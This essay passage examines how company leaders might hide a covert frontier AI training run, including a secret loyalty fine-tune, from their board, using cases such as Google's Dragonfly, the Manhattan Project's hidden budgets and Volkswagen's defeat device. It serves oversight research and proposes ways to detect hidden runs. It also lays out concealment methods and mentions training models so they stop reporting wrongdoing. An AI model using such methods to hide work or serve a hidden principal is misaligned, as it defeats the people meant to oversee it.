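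## How many people would have to know

Leaders can leave a model out of a report to regulators, but the engineers who trained it will still know it exists, and any of them could tell a director or a reporter. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, so leaders hiding a run would want as small a team as possible.

### The staff a run needs

Leading AI companies rarely say who did what on a training run, but developers of openly available models often do. The table uses contributor lists from *Olmo 3* (2025), *Apertus* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

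| Work | People listed | What the work reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the project | 5 (*Olmo 3*) | Nearly everything |
| Designing and training the model | 14 (*Olmo 3*), 12 (*Apertus*) | The model's size and how well it is learning |
| Preparing pretraining data | 19 (*Olmo 3*), 25 (*Apertus*), 11 (*K2-Horizon*) | What a model will read, but not always which model |
| Post-training | 35 (*Apertus*), 30 for data alone (*K2-Horizon*) | How the finished model should behave |
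| Running the computers | 5 (*Olmo 3*) | The number of chips and the length of the job |

Some people do several of these jobs. *K2-Horizon* has 58 entries for its three stages of data work, but they belong to only 35 people, seven of whom worked on all three stages.

A team inside a leading company could reuse data that colleagues had already prepared. Going by the lists, it would then need 5 leaders, 14 people to design and train the model, and 5 to run the computers. That makes 24 people, or 59 with a post-training team as large as Apertus's. So a hidden frontier run might need roughly 25 to 60 people.

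This estimate could easily be too low, because the Olmo 3 and Apertus runs were far smaller than a frontier run. Meta's Llama 3 paper credits more than 500 people, although many of them worked on images, speech and other features that a covert project could skip. A loyalty fine-tune, though, might need only one or two people.

Most of the team could do their jobs without knowing what the run was for. An engineer who keeps 10,000 chips working has to know how many there are and what software they use. The people training the model would see how capable it was becoming, but not whether the chief executive planned to sell it or keep it for himself. It would be much harder to hide a model's secret loyalty from the people who write the post-training examples, because those examples would have to favor someone.

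Even fewer people need to know that the board has not been told. Forty engineers might believe they are working on an approved restricted project, while only the chief executive and two or three others know the directors have never heard of it. The engineers would know of no wrongdoing to report. But one of them could mention the project to a director by chance, so the leaders would still have to swear all forty to secrecy.

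### What other employees find out

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck estimates how much people learn by working at an AI company. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge covers more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher knows and what the company's chief executive knows. Employees don't learn everything because companies keep some projects separate. Buck thinks inside information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but Buck calls for a proper survey.

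OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Both were secret from the public, but many employees presumably knew about them.

AI researchers also gossip. Buck reports that some occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets, and that staff at one company often have good information about another. A rumor about a hidden run could therefore spread quite far, though it might reach researchers at a rival company before a director who isn't friends with any of the engineers.

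### Google's Dragonfly project

The best evidence on how long a large technology company can keep a secret from its own staff comes from Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Executives began discussing it in 2016, and engineers started work in early 2017. About 300 of Google's 88,000 employees, or roughly 0.35%, worked on it (Gallagher, 2018, *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*).

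Most Google employees outside the Dragonfly project knew nothing about it for more than 18 months. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that leaders often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. They warned some staff that they could lose their jobs for talking to colleagues outside the project. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, had the project's teams communicate through his staff, even about technical problems.

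Some of the people who weren't told were entitled to know. Google's privacy and security teams normally review every new product, and six to eight of their members worked on Dragonfly. Four people from the project told The Intercept that executives had shut these reviewers out of key meetings. Yonatan Zunger, the engineer in charge of the privacy review, had planned to present his findings to the chief executive, but nobody told him when the meeting finally took place. Caesar Sengupta, a vice president who helped lead the project, denied that anyone had sidelined the privacy and security teams.

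Sergey Brin, a co-founder and director of the company, said he hadn't known about Dragonfly until the press reported it. Beaumont had told the project's staff that Brin wanted to return to China, but they weren't allowed to discuss it with him. Gallagher could not establish how much the other directors knew.

The secret came out in August 2018, after a whistleblower gave internal documents to The Intercept, according to ChinaFile. The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018) reports that managers quickly cut off access to documents about the project, but more employees then confirmed the story to Reuters, Bloomberg and others.

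Google's privacy team learned from the press that Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches from a Chinese website the company owned, without the usual review. The team confronted the executives, who then stopped the engineers from using the data. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that this more or less stopped the work. The privacy team had the authority to object all along, but for more than a year it didn't know the engineers were using the data.

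Google then began moving engineers to other projects. The Intercept (2019) reported that some employees outside Dragonfly didn't trust this and started watching the company's code. They counted about 500 changes to Dragonfly's code in December and more than 400 in January and February, and found about 100 workers still in the project's cost center. Other sources thought the engineers were just finishing up. Fortune (2019) reported in July that Google had ended the project.

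The code changes for Dragonfly went back to at least August 2017, a year before the leak. As far as the reporting shows, nobody outside the project discovered it through them. Employees found the records useful only after a witness told them the project existed.

A covert training run might not provoke anyone to leak, because training a large model is routine work for engineers at an AI company. Several of Dragonfly's engineers, by contrast, thought the project itself was wrong.

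### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a secret gets out:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

*L* is the chance of exposure within *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know, and *p* is the chance that each of them exposes the secret in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which the formula uses as a constant rate of exposure.

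Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had collected internet data under a program called PRISM, public health researchers in Tuskegee had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and the FBI had used unreliable forensic methods. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

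Grimes estimated the chance that any one person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year. For PRISM, he assumed that the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 knew for six years, which gave a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The Tuskegee study gave almost the same figure, and the FBI case gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times as high. He used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a covert run known to 500 people has only a 0.2% chance of exposure within a year.

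For Dragonfly, with 300 people and 18 months, the same method gives a *p* of about 0.002, which is 500 times the PRISM figure. At that rate, the chance that one of 500 people exposes the run within a year is 47%.

| Basis for *p* | 5 people know | 30 people know | 500 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| FBI forensics | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Dragonfly | 1% | 6% | 47% |

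The Dragonfly row is the most relevant to an AI company, because it comes from engineers at a technology company and counts the people who worked on the project. But it is a single case, and Dragonfly is well known only because it leaked.

These chances are for one year, but a secret model may be useful for much longer than the six weeks it took to train. Based on the Dragonfly figure, a secret that 30 people know has a 16% chance of coming out within three years. People who leave the company still count because they still know the secret. Zunger, the first person from Dragonfly to speak on the record, had left Google the year before.

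### What is wrong with the formula

The formula oddly caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, however many people know, because its yearly rate can't exceed one. The simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) has no such limit. With the Dragonfly figure and 500 people, it gives a one-year chance of 63%, compared with 47% from the original formula.

Soon after publication, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out a different error. The paper's curves for shrinking groups showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations. The version for a group of constant size, used here, didn't change.

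The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the numbers of people guesswork and suggests that *p* is too low given how much people gossip. Counting everyone at the NSA makes *p* too low, because most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. Using only secrets that came out probably makes *p* too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises both objections. Nobody knows how many secrets have survived, so we can't tell which error is larger.

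Hagen also relays an objection from another philosopher, M. Dentith, that the people who exposed these three secrets were employees of the institutions who found out about them, not conspirators. The same could easily happen with a covert run, where a scheduling engineer outside the team might notice the job. A better *N* would include everyone in a position to find out, but that number is much harder to estimate.

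The formula also assumes that people leak independently. Dragonfly suggests they don't, since several new sources came forward within days of the first story. Employees who are afraid to speak alone may feel safer once someone else has spoken.

A leak may also change nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. The press and Congress paid some attention, but according to Hagen the surveillance didn't become an acknowledged fact until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensics, and they ignored him for years.

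A leak can come too late even if everyone believes it. A chief executive who wanted exclusive use of a powerful model for six months would already have had it if the story came out in the seventh month.

### If AI systems do the work

AI systems could reduce the number of people who have to know. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project expects AI research to need fewer people than Dragonfly did, because AI systems will do much of it. He predicts that only a few dozen people will be responsible for judging whether the newest systems can be trusted. With the Dragonfly figure, reducing the group from 500 people to 30 cuts the yearly chance of exposure from 47% to 6%.

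AI agents may also be less likely than people to leak secrets. A company can record everything an agent writes, confine it to one network and erase its memory afterward. An agent has no friends at rival companies, and it can't resign and talk to reporters. Leaders could use other AI systems to watch the remaining human staff for signs of a leak. AI assistants could also give each engineer only the information she needs, so dividing up a project to keep it secret would slow it down less than it would have at Google in 2017.

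AI systems already do some of this research. They accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people they replaced. If they did half the work of a 25-to-60-person project, about 12 to 30 people would still know about it.

Members of a small team would be harder to keep quiet in one respect, because each sees more of the project and could give a fuller account of it than most of the 300 people on Dragonfly could have. Leaders would presumably choose members for loyalty, but would also depend more on each of them, and a disappointed member would be harder to replace.

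AI agents also leave far more detailed records than people do. Their instructions, code changes and often their written reasoning go into logs. If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second for six weeks, they would produce about 180 billion tokens. That is less than a terabyte of text, which is smaller than one copy of a trillion-weight model. Leaders could order staff to delete the logs, but then the team couldn't use them to see why an experiment had failed.

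The agents might not keep quiet either. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed law enforcement or the press when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged bold action. Leaders could train a model not to do this, but they would have to hide that training too.

AI could help internal auditors too, by comparing thousands of training jobs a day with the approved projects.

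Reassigning staff also leaves a trace. If agents take over the work of 20 engineers, the company has to move those engineers to other work, and human resources will record the date. Google's attempt to move people off Dragonfly made their colleagues more suspicious. Companies reorganize all the time, so transfers alone prove little. But if several of a company's best training engineers left their teams a week before an unexplained 10,000-chip job began, a checker with both the staffing and computing records would have good reason to ask what they were working on.

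### Whether a witness would speak

AI company employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, and many hold valuable shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. One Google employee said that a vice president would answer questions about Dragonfly only after the employee verbally promised secrecy.

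California's SB 53 limits such agreements. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not stop certain employees from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

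Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share reports made through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with the chief executive if it accuses him, so an employee could in principle reach the board without going through him. But management sets up the channel, and a six-week run could start and finish between quarterly updates.

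The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator would qualify, but leaders could avoid telling her about the model. The scheduling engineer who noticed the job probably wouldn't qualify. A more general California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but a covert run may not break any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a reporter, as the Dragonfly whistleblower did.

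Government involvement could make speaking out more dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks a company's leaders would probably tell the White House about a secret project, so that the president would see a whistleblower as a traitor and help discredit them. He wants companies to publish the case for their systems' safety and let employees criticize it in public without approval. If employees could already discuss safety openly, later reporting something serious would be a smaller and less risky step.

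### What a witness could prove

An employee who announced online that the company had a secret model would have trouble persuading anyone. People in the AI industry make dramatic claims about unreleased systems so often that many readers would take it for hype. Copies of internal messages, job logs or the model's output would be much more convincing, but taking them could break the law or a contract. The model's weights would be the strongest proof, but taking them would be extremely dangerous.

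A director needs much less proof than the public does. If the scheduling engineer gives her a job number, a date and the number of chips, she knows which of the company's thousands of records to ask for. She can then use her right under Delaware law to demand the original log, so the engineer doesn't have to copy anything.

An engineer can report a secret training run only if she realizes that something is wrong, and she usually can't tell what the board has approved. Staff on Google's Dragonfly project had heard from Beaumont that Brin supported a return to China, and they weren't allowed to ask Brin. An AI company could solve this by giving every large training run an approval number that any employee could check with the board's secretary, without learning what the run was for. An engineer who found a 10,000-chip job with no valid number could report it without judging the model or her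 superiors' motives.

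## The Manhattan Project and later secret budgets

The US government hid the Manhattan Project, its wartime program to build an atomic bomb, from nearly all of Congress for about three years, roughly twice as long as Google hid Dragonfly from most of its staff. Congress has to approve federal spending, so its members were entitled to know about the project, much as a company's directors would be.

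The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the federal government spent in the four budget years to June 1945. The example frontier run, at $700 million, would have been a larger share of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

### Two broad budget lines

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, asked President Roosevelt for the money to go from studying an atomic bomb to building one. He estimated the cost at $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." Bush wanted Congress to approve a sum that the president could spend at his discretion.

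Bush also had a less noble reason to keep the project secret. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes that Bush feared no committee would accept that the bomb was more than science fiction. The official purpose of the secrecy was to keep Germany from learning about the project, but it also spared the project a review it might have failed. A chief executive with a cautious board could hide a training run for the same mix of reasons.

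Most of the money came through two Army accounts. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) names them as the funds of the Corps of Engineers, which handles the Army's construction, and a fund called "Expediting Production." Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised the second fund himself. Both labels were accurate, since the project was building factories in a hurry under an engineer general, Leslie Groves. But a member of Congress who read "expediting production" in 1944 would naturally have thought of tanks and shells.

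Officials first used money that Congress had already approved for these accounts, but when that was no longer enough, they had to ask for more. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how $800 million for the bomb went into a 1944 military spending bill under the same heading. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of the bill's contents. The published report on the hearings covers the item in one vague paragraph about providing the armed forces with modern equipment. It records much debate on other matters, such as the training of air cadets, but nobody questioned this item.

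The final cost was about five times Bush's estimate. An overrun of that size would normally cause trouble in Congress, but most members had never seen the estimate.

### The few who knew

On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall met three House leaders in Speaker Sam Rayburn's office. They explained the bomb and asked for the money. Stimson and Bush told a few senators about it in June. Edmondson puts the total number of informed legislators at seven or eight.

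Officials left as little on paper as they could. They invited one senator by telephone an hour before the meeting and told him not to let even his staff know where he was going. Another senator, Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, recalled in his memoirs that he had never heard of nuclear fission until that day. He could approve the project, but he didn't know enough to judge whether it would work or what it should cost.

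According to Edmondson, Stimson and the other officials asked these men not only to approve the money but also to hide it and discourage questions about it. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that Groves said after the war that congressional leaders had told other members the spending was part of the war effort and could not be questioned. The overseers who knew about the project helped conceal it, because their colleagues trusted them and stopped looking.

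A somewhat larger group knew that there was a secret project. Patterson and Marshall had testified off the record to the House subcommittee that handled military spending, and had mentioned the project "in a general way" to explain the large requests under the two headings. In February 1945 Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several further questions. The members didn't object, and they voted for the project without knowing what it was for.

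### The members who asked

Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and he had received complaints about the project's land purchases. In June 1943 Stimson told him by telephone that the plants were part of an important secret development, and Truman agreed not to investigate them. When his committee later decided to inspect the site near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was making plutonium, the War Department refused.

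Truman probably knew some details of the Manhattan Project before he became president in April 1945, although the Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that he knew none. Wellerstein notes that Truman had come to understand something of the project's goal and revealed it to a constituent. In a July 1943 letter, Truman described the Washington plant as a place to make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. He had a roughly correct answer within weeks of asking, but he didn't act on it because he believed Stimson had a good reason for the secrecy.

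Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste, and he became suspicious of the huge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army wouldn't let him in. Patterson talked him out of a visit in early 1944. A year later Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Patterson went to see Engel on February 24, 1945, along with Groves and two friendlier congressmen, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson said he didn't know the nature of the project himself. He vouched for it by pointing to Bush, the leading industrial companies that held the contracts, and Groves's exclusive work on it. Engel couldn't tell from any of this whether the money was well spent, and the assurances came from the man who supervised one of the accounts that paid for the project.

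Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being." Engel could have received accurate figures without learning the project's purpose. A director who asked about a secret training run might likewise get an accurate breakdown of spending on chips, electricity and salaries.

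Engel was persistent, and the House was due to debate the spending a few days later, when he could have spoken out. Partly for that reason, he was eventually allowed to visit Oak Ridge with a small group of colleagues. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt approved the trip but died before it took place, so Truman had to approve it again. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value, and she found no account by Engel.

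### Auditors and records

Auditors were easier to accommodate than congressmen, because an auditor mainly needs the papers that support each payment. In a 1946 letter on disbursement procedures, the General Accounting Office, Congress's own audit agency, proposed an arrangement to the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The office agreed to have its auditors check the payments at the group's premises and to submit their names to the group for approval beforehand.

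The Manhattan Project kept thorough records. Groves commissioned an internal history in late 1944, and The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History* lists its 36 volumes, which include a volume on fiscal procedures and a chapter on contacts with legislators. Only a handful of copies existed. Government officials expected to account for the money one day, and Groves had good reason to fear an investigation if the bomb failed. Leaders hiding a training run from their board would have less reason to keep such a history, though their engineers would still need many of the technical records.

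### What people could see from outside

The bomb required factories, towns and raw materials on a scale that nobody could conceal. The table lists the main traces and what people who noticed them usually concluded.

| Trace | Who noticed | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 59,000 acres in Tennessee and over 400,000 in Washington State | Displaced farmers, Truman's committee | An unfair or wasteful land deal |
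| Up to about 300 megawatts of electricity at Oak Ridge | The regional power authority | A very large war plant |
| About 120,000 workers | Local residents, members of Congress | Waste and expensive housing |
| About 14,700 tons of silver, borrowed for electrical equipment | The US Treasury | A secret military use |
| No new American papers on nuclear fission | Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist | An atomic bomb project |

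The electricity came to about 1% of the national supply. The example training run would use about 200 megawatts, or 0.04% of today's supply.

People running other war programs also noticed the project's demands, much as researchers at an AI company notice a shortage of chips. *Priorities Program*, part of the Manhattan District's internal history, covers how the project obtained scarce goods under wartime production controls. It has a section on measures to keep the project's orders from interfering with other production. Such measures would also have given fewer officials a reason to complain.

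People who came close to discovering the Manhattan Project often got its purpose wrong. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the Cleveland Press, returned from a vacation in New Mexico and wrote about a closed city there. It was Los Alamos, where physicists were designing the bomb. Raper named its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, but the rumors he passed on were about chemical weapons, new explosives and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. An employee who discovered a large hidden training run could likewise be wrong about its purpose.

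Flyorov correctly inferred the project's purpose from what was missing in physics journals. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and he expected foreign physicists to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he looked through recent journals at the university in Voronezh. He found no response, and saw that the leading American specialists, who had begun voluntarily withholding papers in 1940, had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

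He knew who had been publishing, how often, and on what, so he was struck by a gap that would have meant nothing to a librarian. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a researcher who notices that three colleagues who used to post results every week have stopped. That is easy to notice and hard for leaders to prevent, although parental leave or a move to a new product team would produce the same silence.

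The Soviet government had better evidence than Flyorov's letter. Spies had reported on British bomb research in 1941 and later supplied details from Los Alamos, so the Soviet leadership knew far more about the bomb than most members of Congress, which was funding it. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) cites a page of the internal history from 1944 in which officials still believed they had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

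American officials knew that the project leaked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that they opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures. The secret survived hundreds of small exposures, whereas the earlier formula for leaks treats the first exposure as the end of a secret. Most people who talked knew only a fragment, and editors followed a wartime censorship code that asked them not to print such details. Rayburn once saw one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. The reporter dropped the story after Rayburn said that a good American wouldn't write it.

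### Secret budgets in peacetime

The Federation of American Scientists traces several practices of later secret programs to the Manhattan Project, including hidden budgets and telling Congress as little as possible. These were improvised during the war, but the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 gave them a permanent legal basis.

The Act lets the CIA receive money from other departments' budgets despite the usual limits on such transfers, so its funds can pass through Congress under another agency's name. It doesn't have to publish how many people it employs or what it pays them. For confidential purposes, the director can account for spending by signing a certificate, which the law treats as a sufficient voucher, so auditors aren't entitled to any other record of what the money bought.

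The General Accounting Office continued to audit some of the agency's ordinary spending. It stopped in the early 1960s because it couldn't get enough access to do the job properly, and its withdrawal at least made the gap in oversight clear.

To build the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, the CIA drew on a reserve fund that its director, Allen Dulles, could spend without a new vote in Congress. President Eisenhower approved the project late in 1954. Richard Bissell, who ran it, agreed to pay the aircraft maker Lockheed about $22.5 million for 20 planes. In February 1955 he mailed more than $1 million in checks to the home of Lockheed's chief designer, Kelly Johnson, to keep the payment out of the company's normal channels.

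Dulles told two senators about the U-2 in February 1956, and then two members of the House Appropriations Committee, including John Taber, who had suggested giving Engel a cost breakdown in 1945. Hardly anyone else in Congress knew until the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Soviet radar had tracked the first flight over the country in July 1956, so once again the adversary knew about a secret program years before most of the people responsible for overseeing it.

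The Defense Department's version of this arrangement is called a special access program. Ordinary secret information is open to anyone with the right security clearance who needs it for their work. A special access program adds its own list of approved people, and the department may deny that the most sensitive programs exist. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2007) put US spending on classified projects of all kinds at $32 billion a year, nearly double the level before the September 2001 attacks, though this figure is not official.

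Since 1987, federal law has required the department to report to Congress on these programs every year, and normally to wait 30 days after giving notice before starting a new one. The defense secretary can withhold a program from the regular report, but must then inform the chair and the senior opposition member of each of four committees. That is eight members of Congress, about as many as knew about the bomb in 1944. The law now specifies who must be told, whereas Stimson could choose whom to tell and when.

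Tight secrecy can also keep bad news from senior officials. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the A-12, a Navy attack plane under development in a special access program, was broadly on track. About five weeks later the contractors admitted that it was late and would exceed its maximum price. Cheney canceled it in January 1991.

### The National Reconnaissance Office

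The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, was a secret from 1961 until 1992. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Dennis DeConcini and John Warner, announced that the NRO was building a headquarters near Dulles airport in Virginia for more than $300 million. They said they had not known its cost.

The complex had about a million square feet of space and was visible from the road. Local people had been told it belonged to Rockwell, a defense contractor, and had no reason to doubt that an aerospace company would build offices there. The senators knew about the NRO and oversaw its budget, but the agency had spread the cost of the buildings through its general running costs instead of listing it separately. The committee had received pieces of the information over several years without seeing a total.

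An inquiry by the CIA and the Defense Department found that the NRO hadn't intended to mislead Congress, although it had failed to follow the budget guidelines. Some senators weren't convinced, but if the inquiry was right, Congress overlooked a $300 million project even though nobody lied. An AI company's board could overlook a training run in the same way if the run's cost were divided among "research computing," "testing" and "infrastructure" and nobody added up the parts.

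In September 1995, newspapers reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money. By May 1996, further checks had raised the figure to nearly $4 billion, probably more than half of what the agency spent in a year. Its director and deputy director had lost their jobs that February.

The NRO's programs had each collected money in advance for satellites that ran late or cost less than planned. Managers kept separate accounts, and because the programs were secret from one another, few people could see more than one, and nobody had the total of the balances. Congress had approved every dollar, so no account needed to contain a false entry.

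Unspent reserves deserve attention in a search for a covert run because a project can draw on them without new approval. Dulles paid for the U-2 that way. At an AI company, the equivalent would be chip-hours that the board approved for one project but its manager never used. A quarterly list of unused allocations and who controls each one would show how much computing power leaders could use without another request.

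### How far the comparison holds

Roosevelt, Dulles and the NRO's directors acted for the state, so they could lawfully refuse to answer most questions, and anyone who exposed them risked prison. A chief executive who turned away a member of the company's board, as Patterson turned away Engel, would probably lose if the board member sued in Delaware. Chief executives can threaten employees with dismissal or a lawsuit, but they can't ask newspapers to suppress a story for the sake of the war.

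Loyalty also helped the government keep the secret. Truman stopped asking about the project because the country was at war and he trusted Stimson. An AI company's directors may admire their chief executive, but they have less reason to think that asking questions could get people killed, and some of its engineers may well think that people could die if they stay silent.

In other ways a company has an easier task. Groves had to build whole towns, and the National Constitution Center estimates that Oak Ridge alone housed about 75,000 workers. A training run on existing chips needs no land and may need only a few dozen people. It can also finish in six weeks, whereas Groves had to fend off Congress for three budget cycles.

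The Manhattan Project is stronger evidence about secrecy than most exposed secrets because the government, not a leaker, revealed it, announcing the bomb after dropping it on Hiroshima in August 1945. Including it reduces the bias from studying only secrets that failed, but we can't infer from one success during a world war how often a company could keep a similar secret.

The budget method transfers best to companies, since it depends very little on the powers of a state. Suppose a board approves $5 billion for "research computing" and the chief executive privately tells the chair and two other directors about a $700 million project within it. The run is still covert, and telling those three makes it harder to find, because the chair can assure the other six directors that everything is in order if they ask. The six could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which directors must hear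 about restricted projects, as the 1987 law does for Congress, and by choosing at least one of those directors themselves.

### If a government classifies the project

A company's leaders could gain some of the state's powers if a government classified their project. This is plausible because Kokotajlo expects leaders with a secret project to tell the White House.

Classifying a training run could keep some of the company's directors from seeing it. Under US rules for contractors that handle classified information, the chair of the board and certain senior managers need security clearances, but the board can pass a resolution excluding its other members from the classified work. Those members' right to inspect company records would then be of little use, because a state court is very unlikely to order a company to show classified documents to someone without a clearance.

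A company's accounts could also change, because the Securities Exchange Act makes a national security exception to its rule that listed companies keep accurate books. A person who cooperates with a federal agency on such a matter is exempt if the agency's head has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency's head renews it, and the agency must report its use of the exception to the congressional intelligence committees. With such a directive, a company could lawfully record a training run as something else, which its leaders could not do on their own authority.

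Employees would face criminal penalties for talking to a reporter. They could still go to an agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but these bodies would look at whether the government's program was lawful and well run, and might have little interest in whether the chief executive had misled his board.

Classification also brings in observers whom the chief executive doesn't employ. Government program managers would want to know what they were paying for, and security officers would keep lists of everyone with access. A chief executive who wanted a model for himself might find it harder to hide the project from them than from his own directors. If he worked with a few officials to get it, hardly anyone outside the group would be in a position to object.

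A false claim that a project is classified would conceal it much less effectively than real classification, because real classified work at a company normally has a contract, a clearance for the building, and a form that specifies which parts of the work are secret. A director who hears that a project is classified can ask a cleared colleague to confirm with the agency that these exist. For most programs that should show whether the claim is true, but an agency may refuse to confirm that a special access program exists to anyone who isn't on the program's access list.

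## Volkswagen, Theranos and other corporate concealment

Companies have kept damaging secrets for years without a government's legal powers. Managers at Volkswagen and Uber hid wrongdoing from regulators, and the founders of Theranos and FTX deceived people about the business itself. Courts and investigators have since established in unusual detail which employees in each case saw the evidence and what they did about it.

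### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen managers realized they couldn't build a diesel engine that would both meet strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. Their engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing the official emissions test, in which it runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The software let the emissions controls work properly during the test but weakened them on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put software of this kind in about 11 million cars worldwide.

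Volkswagen admitted the details for its roughly 585,000 American cars in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The agreement doesn't give the software's development cost, but it can't have been much for a company of that size. If 100 engineers had worked on the software full time for a year at €100,000 each, the total of €10 million would have been less than 0.1% of the roughly €13 billion Volkswagen spent on research and development in 2014.

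Some engineers objected early. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that an existing version of the software, from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, was pure test-cheating and absolutely could not go into the American cars. That fall, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. His successor made the same decision after a heated meeting in October 2007. These engineers understood what the software did, but they complained to the managers who wanted it.

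In 2012, parts were failing in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving those cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two senior supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

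Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by measuring emissions from three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the study in March 2014. California's air regulator asked the company for an explanation, and for more than a year Volkswagen staff falsely blamed causes such as driving patterns and technical faults.

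The university could show that something was wrong but couldn't make Volkswagen explain it. The regulators forced an explanation by threatening to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting with the California regulator. The next day an employee ignored his instructions and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. The US government made the violation public on September 18, more than nine years after work on the software began.

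Volkswagen employees destroyed evidence just before the company admitted what it had done. Its American lawyers were preparing a notice ordering staff to keep all relevant documents. A company lawyer in Germany told engineers that the notice was coming and they should "check" their files, which several took as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them. A director investigating a possible covert run would therefore be wise to have someone copy the job logs before telling anyone else about the investigation.

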